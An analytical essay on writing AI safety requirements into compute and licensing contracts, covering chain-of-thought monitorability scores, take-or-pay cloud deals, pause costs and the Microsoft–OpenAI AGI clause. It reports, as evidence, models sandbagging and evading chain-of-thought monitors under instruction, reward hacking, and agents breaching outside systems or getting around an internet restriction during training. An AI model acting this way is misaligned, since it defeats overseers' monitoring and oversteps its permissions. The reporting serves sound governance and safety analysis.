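# Contracting for AI safety requirements that cannot yet be specified

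## What is being contracted for, and why can it not be written down?

Companies that develop large AI systems buy most of what they need from other companies, and they often commit years in advance. Their contracts can specify a price, a quantity and a delivery date. Safety requirements are harder to specify because the features that will determine how dangerous a future system is may not have names yet when the parties sign. Whether a contract can still secure those features is partly a question for contract lawyers and for economists, who have studied agreements with gaps for decades. It also depends on what AI researchers can measure.

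A chip maker, such as Nvidia, designs the processors used to train and run AI systems and sells many of them to cloud providers. A cloud provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, puts the chips into data centres and rents out the capacity. Chips and data-centre capacity are together called compute. A data licensor, such as a newspaper publisher or the owner of an online forum, holds rights in text or images and sells permission to train on them. An AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, buys compute and data, uses them to train a model, and sells access to it. Some firms fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models.

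They sign early because computing capacity takes a long time to build. A data centre needs land, a building, a grid connection, and chips, whose maker has to book factory time. The provider usually borrows to fund this, and lenders want a customer who has already promised to pay. The developer wants to know that the capacity will exist when its next model is ready to train, and that a rival will not have taken it. Data licences run for years because the licensor wants steady income and the developer wants a steady supply of new material. Models change much faster than buildings, so a five-year compute contract will normally cover several generations of models, most of them not yet designed when the contract is signed.

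### A property that had no name

A safety-relevant property is any feature of an AI system, or of how its developer trains or runs it, that affects the risk of serious harm. One such property that is hard to specify is whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. A second program, the monitor, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. The signs are sometimes blatant, as when models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning.

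A contract signed in 2022 would probably not have mentioned any of this. Lanham, an AI safety researcher, proposed *Externalized reasoning oversight* on the forum LessWrong in August 2022, and a lawyer drafting a cloud contract would have had to read that forum to know of it. Three years later, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described the property under that name and asked developers to track it.

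Korbak and colleagues also explained why it might not last. In the Transformer, the design used in nearly all leading models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text that the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks the model only tends to write its reasoning down, which is much less dependable. They listed several developments that could weaken both the need to write reasoning down and the tendency to do so, including more training on final results alone, training that directly shapes the chain of thought, and new designs that let a model do more of its reasoning internally.

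In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added that the worrying findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

How does one measure such a decline? According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performs a task and a monitor, in this case GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. Some tests slip a hint into the task, and the monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the answer. Others ask the monitor to identify the steps Astra took on a problem with few valid solutions, or to predict some property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task. OpenAI then summarises the monitor's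 accuracy in a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

Whether Astra would have met a clause requiring each new model to be "at least as monitorable as the last" depends on what the monitor could read. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, whether the monitor could read everything or only the chain of thought. With only the chain of thought, the lower score was mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When the monitor could see only actions and final answers, Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

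Researchers also disagree on how to calculate the score. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses successful runs in which the experimenters had planted a hint or made a similar change. It divides the share of those runs in which the monitor credits the change by the minimum share of the successes that the change must have caused, and caps the result at 1. The formula leaves out false alarms on runs without the change, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 1, while g-mean² would give it zero.

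Even an agreed score would need a pass mark. Korbak and colleagues said it is unclear how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given domain. OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not published the limit. When Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra on looped Transformers, which run data through the same layers repeatedly, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's increased control over its own chain of thought, but the experts' larger fear was that other developers would copy the technique and take it further. Four years after Lanham's post, a drafter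 who wanted to require monitorability would still not know what level to set.

### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call a contract like this incomplete. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) uses a deliberately loose definition, under which a contract is incomplete if it is less fully contingent on the "state of the world" than the parties might like. The state of the world is how the uncertainties about the future turn out. A complete cloud contract would set an instruction and a price for every way that AI research might go over five years. Maskin finds three main reasons in the literature why contracts fall short of that. His paper is not about AI, so the AI examples that follow are illustrations.

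One reason is that the parties or the court may be unable to establish the relevant facts. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or arbitrator. Suppose a contract requires a developer to stop work on any model that scores above some level on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of that kind, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had sandbagged. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is not evidence that it would sandbag unprompted. But an arbitrator who saw only the lower score could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or was hiding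 it, and the developer might not be able to tell either.

Another reason is that the parties may fail to foresee a circumstance, or may be unable to describe it. These are slightly different failures. To most people drafting contracts in early 2022, reasoning monitorability was simply unforeseen. A better-informed pair of firms might expect that some new property will matter by the fourth year and still be unable to put it into words; that is an indescribable contingency. (Maskin himself thinks that indescribability matters much less to the parties' welfare than economists had assumed, provided they can put probabilities on their future payoffs.)

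Cost is another reason to leave requirements unwritten. A thorough monitorability schedule would need a minimum score for each kind of test, at each length of reasoning, for each thing the monitor may read. It would also have to name the monitor and give a rule for replacing it once a better one exists. Lawyers and engineers could draft all this today, but they would have to redo much of it for the next model. Maskin grants that cost is a valid reason but sets it aside because economists have no widely accepted way of measuring the cost of specifying contingencies.

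In 2022, monitorability was hard to write into a contract because hardly anyone could describe it. Many people now can, but it is still hard to prove and expensive to specify. A drafter who learns the name of a new property has made progress, but naming it does not fill the gap in the contract.

### The developer's other incomplete contract

The developer faces the same problem again when it trains the model. Training uses a reward function, a rule that sets how much each action is worth in each situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every action in every state of the world, and designers, like firms, cannot write one. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in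 a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

The reasons contracts are incomplete apply fairly well to AI. Designers do not think of everything, and at some point they decide that specifying more isn't worth the effort. Contracts are also limited by facts that a court cannot verify, much as AI designers are limited by goals that no known technique can train into a system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them instead of treating them as bad engineering.

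Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because courts would make her pay for the damage, employers would hear about it, and she would feel ashamed. A robot given only the same reward knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will similarly need systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action.

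They also warn, drawing on the economics of measurement, that rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the part that is not, as when teachers paid by test scores focus on test preparation. Sometimes the better contract leaves the measurable term out. This seems relevant to monitorability. A developer could train a model directly to write a reassuring chain of thought, but Korbak and colleagues warn that such training may make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

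Hadfield returned to the argument with a larger group. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply it to large language models, whose reward usually comes from human judgments. People compare two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. If the two answers receive scores r₁ and r₂, the model puts the probability that people prefer the first at

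exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The scores are based on comparisons that people made and are extrapolated to all other cases, which is where the gaps arise. For example, a model rewarded for helpfulness may learn to give long answers because length raised the score.

The paper then sorts possible remedies by the institution they imitate. A model might learn from social norms what suits a given setting. Welfare economics offers ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Contracts and law provide standard documentation, as well as written principles against which a model criticises its own answers. Stanczak and colleagues leave the technical details open, so this is more a research agenda than a tested method. They also raise a doubt about the metaphor itself, because treating alignment as a contract to be completed makes it look like a matter between a designer and a model, and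 draws attention away from who gets to set the terms and who has no say.

The metaphor should also be taken lightly because the model does not sign anything. In Stanczak and colleagues' formal version, the model "rejects" a contract when training fails to produce the desired output, which is very different from refusal in the legal sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that penalties imposed from outside, such as damages or lost business, seem difficult to apply to AI. The comparison explains well why objectives have gaps, but it does not identify a party that could be sued.

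Progress on one of the two problems does not solve the other. Even if a cloud provider and a developer could specify exactly the safety they wanted, a well-intentioned developer might still fail to produce a model that met the specification. OpenAI describes preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought as a core goal of its research, and monitorability fell anyway. If developers could instead make a model do exactly what they chose, the provider would still have no assurance about what they would choose, especially once a safer model turned out to be slower or more expensive. They might even have good reasons to choose differently, since Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer could justifiably give up a little monitorability for a large gain in alignment.

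### An invented five-year contract

In an example with invented firms and figures, a cloud provider called Fellgate and an AI developer called Orrin sign a contract that runs from January 2027 to December 2031. Fellgate will supply 200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Orrin will pay $2 billion a year, $10 billion in all. The contract is take-or-pay, meaning that Orrin owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Fellgate relies on that promise to borrow, build and order chips.

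The parties take safety seriously and know the research of their day. Orrin promises to run a monitor on its models' chains of thought. It also promises to keep the models' g-mean² score, measured with a named monitor on a named set of tests, at least as high as it was at signing. Finally, it promises to develop its models "responsibly", a word that neither side defines.

In the spring of 2029, researchers describe a new property, and evidence soon suggests that models without it are far more likely to cause serious harm. Orrin's newest model passes every test in the contract but lacks the property. Retraining would take about six months, during which Orrin would leave most of Fellgate's capacity idle but still owe $1 billion for it.

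## What do long-term chip and cloud contracts say about safety, and what do they cost a developer that stops?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is in roughly the same position as the invented developer Orrin, but with more suppliers and much larger sums. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. To sell them, it had to publish a prospectus, a document that describes a company's business and risks to investors. The prospectus gives an unusually full account of what a leading developer has promised its suppliers. The supply terms that journalists have reported from it cover amounts, dates and ways of ending the contracts, but not the safety of the models.

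### Paying whether or not the chips run

In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Its story, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or would owe it regardless of how much capacity it used. The public version, released in October, gave a larger figure for SpaceX, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic's main cloud agreements compare as follows.

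| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes any shortfall in spending |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | similar to Google |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to correct it |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | either side may give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

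Anthropic also has about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, and neither party can cancel them unless there is a default.

Anthropic owes at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported that Anthropic's amended prospectus of November disclosed a larger total of about $900.9 billion, which counts commitments of all kinds, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. The contracts run from one to 20 years, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026).

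OpenAI's obligations are harder to establish because it has filed its prospectus only confidentially. Its best-known infrastructure plan, Stargate, has a headline figure of $500 billion, but CNA notes that OpenAI expects to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. That figure is therefore not what OpenAI itself owes, and it doesn't show how much OpenAI would have to pay for capacity it didn't use.

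The Google and Amazon agreements are take-or-pay contracts, like Orrin's. Anthropic told investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The cost to a developer that stops work depends on when the parties measure the shortfall. If they measure it once, at the end of seven years, the developer could stop for two months and make up the spending later, but if they measure it every month, it must pay the shortfall for those two months and can't make it up.

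These contracts can be very exact about things the parties can count. In June 2026 Google, which also needed more capacity, agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX had until 30 September to supply the chips, plus a month's grace, after which Google could either terminate the contract or take fewer chips and pay proportionately less. An equally exact safety clause would need a similar deadline, a period for fixing any failure, and a remedy that grows with the size of the failure. Lawyers could already draft those terms for monitorability, but they have no measure of it as simple as a number of chips.

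### SpaceX, Anthropic and the right to take chips back

Either side can leave the SpaceX agreements fairly soon, unlike the others in the table. They are also the ones in which the supplier has publicly claimed a right related to safety.

In February 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explained that users of SpaceX's own chatbot, Grok, had never filled the data centre. Anthropic needed more computing capacity because it had planned for tenfold annual growth and was growing at an annualised rate of eightyfold.

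By the following day, Musk had claimed on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took "actions that harm humanity". This is the closest thing to a safety term that anyone has publicly connected with a large compute contract. But Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the formal press release did not include it and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

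Two weeks later SpaceX published a prospectus for its share sale. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes on his technology blog, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the total over the full term, which was the headline figure most people saw.

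Musk then described the deal differently. NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reported that on 28 May he wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He called the deal "a 180-day lease" with 90 days' notice for mutual cancellation after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. Within a month, he had given two different reasons for taking the chips back, to protect humanity and to let SpaceX use them.

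The two accounts of the deal's length are closer than they look. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, added that the right to give notice began only after an initial three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant, although his wording would put the earliest exit at nine months. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* calculated that six months was worth at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline value. SpaceX's accounts also show $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026), far less than the roughly $75 billion that the Anthropic and Google deals alone came to at full term.

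Nobody outside the companies can look up the answer, because SpaceX did not publish the agreement. On 29 May the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the reply. A company need not file an ordinary commercial contract unless its business depends substantially on it, and SpaceX argued that its business did not. It said the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left, and noted that either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. The exit clause thus became a reason to keep the rest of the contract private, including any clause about harm to humanity.

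The deal grew over the summer, and by October the parties had amended it to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can now give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the first could end in about April 2027 and the second in about June. In November an unconfirmed note on X claimed that the contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, and Infobae found no report that either side had given notice. Neither the sentences journalists have quoted from Anthropic's prospectus nor the passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's mentions a right to reclaim compute because of harm.

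Even if the contract contains the right exactly as Musk worded it, the right would be a poor fit for the problem Fellgate and Orrin face in 2029. Orrin's model lacks the new property but hasn't yet harmed anyone, and a right that depends on "actions that harm humanity" would become available only after the harm everyone wanted to prevent. The phrase is also very broad. When Musk called Anthropic's AI evil in February, his complaint was that it was biased against certain groups of people, and a supplier who believed that could presumably argue that it had already harmed humanity. A later section discusses how a court would read such words. A developer would also worry about who gets to invoke them. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the person running the provision mattered more than the provision itself, and here that person also runs a competing AI developer.

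A party that uses the ordinary 90-day exit does not have to give a reason, so the contract does not have to define the safety requirement in advance. If researchers discovered a new safety-relevant property in 2028, SpaceX could tell Anthropic that it would stay only if the next model had it, even if no one had foreseen the property in 2026. This is a real advantage of short contracts for securing requirements that nobody can yet specify. But SpaceX could also use the same threat to ask for more money, or carry it out because Grok needed the chips. Ninety days is also a long time to keep supplying compute to a model that SpaceX believes is dangerous.

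Using the exit would be expensive for SpaceX too. One customer, which SpaceX did not name but Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX told the SEC that it could find another tenant, which would reduce the loss. A supplier can more easily be strict with one customer when others are waiting, so its power to insist on safety is probably greater when chips are scarcer.

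Few suppliers could offer terms like these. SpaceX had already built Colossus 1 for its own use in 2024, and an analyst told Roytburg that the main remaining expense was electricity. A provider that has not yet built its capacity needs a customer who cannot leave, for the same reasons that Fellgate insisted on take-or-pay. For example, neither party can cancel Anthropic's leases connected with Broadcom unless there is a default, so a supplier that became alarmed about Anthropic's models in 2029 could cancel only by showing that the contract already treated the problem as a default.

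### Acceptable use and suspension

Suppliers have some power over customers who misbehave during a contract. Cloud companies generally publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, and reserve the right to suspend those who break it. These policies usually prohibit activities such as fraud, spreading malware and attacking other people's computers.

These are rules about conduct, so they have the same weakness as Musk's statement. Training a model with a hidden defect is not fraud, and a provider relying on such a policy would normally have to wait until the model, or somebody using it, did something the policy forbids. Suspending a company that serves millions of people would also affect its customers. Stopping a developer's training runs might be sensible, but cutting off a hospital or bank that uses its existing models might do harm. To stop only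 the training, a supplier would need a contract that distinguished between the two uses and a way to tell them apart.

More promisingly, published cloud terms can include documents that the provider updates later. Cloudflare's *Enterprise Subscription Terms of Service* (2025) define several of the agreement's documents, including its data-processing terms and service levels, as the "then current" version at a web address. Cloudflare provides network services, not AI training clusters, but the same drafting would work for either. A provider could keep a safety policy at such an address and add monitorability to it the same year researchers described it. But a developer with $100 billion at stake might not agree to let its supplier rewrite the rules unilaterally.

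Anthropic may already have agreed to a safety clause, such as one letting Google inspect a training run, without having had to disclose it. Customers of its size negotiate their own agreements, which can replace the standard terms and are mostly private. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, such as what a company owes and when those obligations can end. Even financial disclosures can be incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) noted that Anthropic left the total of its commitments out of the public prospectus in October. Anthropic supplied the figure only in the November amendment. The absence of safety terms from the filings is therefore weak evidence that the contracts lack them.

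### What an idle data centre costs

Critics of very large compute commitments worry that they discourage developers from stopping when something goes wrong, as Orrin's bill for idle capacity might. For a real example, at the SpaceX price of $1.25 billion a month, an idle day costs about $41 million. The table gives the cost of two lengths of pause for this and larger commitments, treating 90 days as three months. Its last row uses an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

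| Commitment | Two weeks wholly idle | 90 days wholly idle |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX at the June 2026 price | $0.58 billion | $3.75 billion |
| SpaceX at the October 2026 price | $1.4 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Anthropic's five biggest deals | $4.0 billion | $26 billion |

Anthropic could afford the amounts in the first column. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale brought in more. The bottom right-hand figure would have used up about a fifth of that. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that its revenue mostly varies with use while many of its infrastructure costs do not, so slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. A long enough pause would have the same effect as slow growth.

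But the table shows what the developer pays during a pause, and under take-or-pay it would owe that fee even if it kept going. The pause itself costs the developer whatever the chips would have produced, and the size of that loss depends on what else it can do with them.

A developer that stops training can still put much of its contracted compute to use. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware attributes only $2.38 billion to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs all of its compute as one shared resource, and it told investors that customers consistently want more than it can supply. When it stops training, it can therefore give the chips to people who are waiting to use its existing models. The SpaceX capacity went largely to serving customers from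 the start, so a pause in training might not have left much of Colossus 1 idle. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had doubled some usage limits for its coding product because of the deal.

A simple formula puts these points together:

net cost = fee for the period × share of capacity that the pause frees × (1 − share of its fee recovered).

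Two weeks of compute at SpaceX's October price costs $1.4 billion. If the pause frees two-thirds of the capacity, roughly the share of Anthropic's compute that does not serve customers, and other uses recover 80% of the fee for that share, the net cost is about $190 million. The 80% is an assumption and could be too low. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Additional customers would surely bring in less than the average, but the developer would lose money by the switch only if they brought in less than a dollar per dollar of compute. Over a few weeks, a developer that stops training could even gain financially.

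The formula is less reassuring in some of the cases that matter most for safety. If the problem lies in a model that customers already use, the developer can't solve it by using the chips to serve them more of that model, so it has to run an older one or leave the chips idle. It can sublet the capacity only if its contract allows that, and the new tenant may well be a rival that uses the chips to train a model with the same defect. Orrin's six-month pause would achieve little if another developer used Fellgate's data centre during those months to do the work Orrin had stopped. Resale also works only while other developers carry on. SpaceX could say that its chips were easy to place because of a shortage, which an industry-wide pause would end. The more complete the pause, the closer a developer's costs come to the full figures in the table.

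A developer that stops also risks losing customers. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. A developer barely notices a two-week delay to its next model, but a six-month delay may send customers to a competitor, even if the developer rents its chips by the hour. For long pauses, this risk is probably a bigger deterrent than paying for idle capacity, and it would remain even if a contract waived the developer's fees while it fixed a safety problem.

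### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026 while carrying commitments of this size. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model improves by receiving rewards for what it does. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August.

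Anthropic's own models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. In September, one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India reported that this incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the public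 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

These episodes show that a developer with enormous fixed payments will sometimes stop, but they do little to show whether those payments make its pauses shorter. There is no public evidence that compute contracts lengthened or shortened any of the pauses. The companies explained the pauses by citing incidents and safeguards, and a company that restarted early because of its cloud bill would have little reason to announce it. Determining the effect of the contracts would require records of internal deliberations, or enough pauses by developers with different contracts to compare.

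The pauses were also of the kind that costs a developer least under a take-or-pay contract. The August pauses were partial and lasted weeks, so the companies could probably use much of the capacity for other work. OpenAI's September pause covered running the most capable models with tools as well as training them, which would have ruled out some other uses for the chips, but OpenAI could still train smaller models and serve many of its customers. Anthropic expanded its agreements with SpaceX between May and October, a period that included its own pause, so it evidently did not decide to keep its commitments small in case it had to stop again.

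Anthropic's statements to investors suggest that competition discourages stopping more than contracts do. It acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Zvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier models on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The two pressures are hard to separate, however, because a developer that falls behind still has to pay for its chips. R&D World adds that public shareholders will want to see expensive compute turn into revenue every quarter. Anthropic has had such shareholders only since November. Its pause and both of OpenAI's came before then, and all three were much shorter than the six months that Orrin would need.

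## What happened to the Microsoft–OpenAI clause that depended on AGI?

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract in which valuable rights depended on what OpenAI's models could do, whereas Anthropic's payments to its cloud suppliers, as far as outsiders can tell, do not depend on its models' abilities. From 2019 Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing capacity, and received rights to OpenAI's technology that would stop at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most kinds of work as well as people can. Nobody had built such a system or could say exactly how to recognise one. The clause lasted in some form for nearly seven years, and OpenAI is not known to have invoked it.

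| Version | Who decided | What had to be shown | Source of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | a system that meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter | announcement and court exhibit |
| 2023 | apparently still OpenAI | systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | AGI, under an unpublished definition | announcement |
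| February 2026 | no change | no change | joint statement |
| April 2026 | nobody | only dates and sums of money | announcement |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. To raise more money, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In the announcement, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described AGI as a system that could reach world-expert level in more fields than any one person. The 36-page contract, which became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, used a different definition. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That is nearly word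 for word the definition in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which states its mission.

A system could fit one description of AGI but not the other. A system that had mastered physics, mathematics and music might match Brockman's description and still be useless in most paid jobs. One that did ordinary office work better than most clerks might come closer to the Charter's definition without being a world expert in anything.

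VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover that system. Declaring AGI would therefore have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft, which had helped pay for it. The board's duty to the nonprofit's mission might have made it more trustworthy than an ordinary company board, but it still belonged to OpenAI and would have been deciding Microsoft's rights.

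These were commercial terms, only indirectly connected to safety. Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI did not have to license any given technology and would refuse if doing so went against its mission. Excluding AGI from the licence served a similar purpose, because the nonprofit could decide what to do with a very powerful system while no partner had the right to sell it. But the exclusion did not require anyone to test a system or delay its release, so OpenAI could have declared AGI, ended Microsoft's rights to it and started selling it the next day.

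### What the profit test measured

The 2019 contract had a vague trigger, and the party that would benefit from it decided when it applied. A second agreement, in 2023, addressed the vagueness by adding a profit threshold. The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders know about it from The Information, a technology news site, which described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the central passage. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion. The Decoder, summarising the same report, presents the figure as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's.

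Profit is much easier to prove than general intelligence because accountants already measure it, but it depends on many things besides capability. If a rival released an equally good model at a tenth of the price, OpenAI's profits would collapse even though its own model was no less capable. Cheaper chips would raise them. A fairly narrow product with no competitors might pass the test, while a system that OpenAI kept off the market because it was dangerous would earn nothing. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would have to forecast what a system could earn, which removes much of the advantage of using an audited number.

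The test makes more sense as a measure of whether investors could get their money back. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and $100 billion was the point at which the earliest investors would have received everything they were promised. Until its systems could earn that much, OpenAI could not declare AGI and cut off Microsoft's access to the technology that was supposed to repay its investment. This change helped Microsoft considerably, because the threshold was probably many years away. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

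It's unclear how much the clause still mattered after that. One source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, says a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board under the pre-2025 terms would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Fortune (2025) also mentions reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. That worry is a little surprising if the profit test was as strict as The Information reported. Perhaps Microsoft was worried because OpenAI would have made the forecast itself.

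### A panel to check the declaration

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI still chose whether to make a declaration, since the announced terms included nothing that let Microsoft request one.

The new agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been achieved. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not explain that phrase, which is the only explicit mention of safety among its terms. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

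Two important terms still had no fixed end date. Microsoft's rights would remain exclusive until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The companies did not publish the percentage, but OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so a hypothetical 10% share would have cost it at least $2 billion for each year without verification. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to want an early finding of AGI and Microsoft an equally strong reason to want a late one.

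Another term in the 2019 deal gave Microsoft the leverage to demand all this. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the limited partners' contributions, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of the year. Microsoft approved the conversion and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business. In return, Microsoft got a stake of about 27%, OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and an AGI clause that could harm Microsoft much less.

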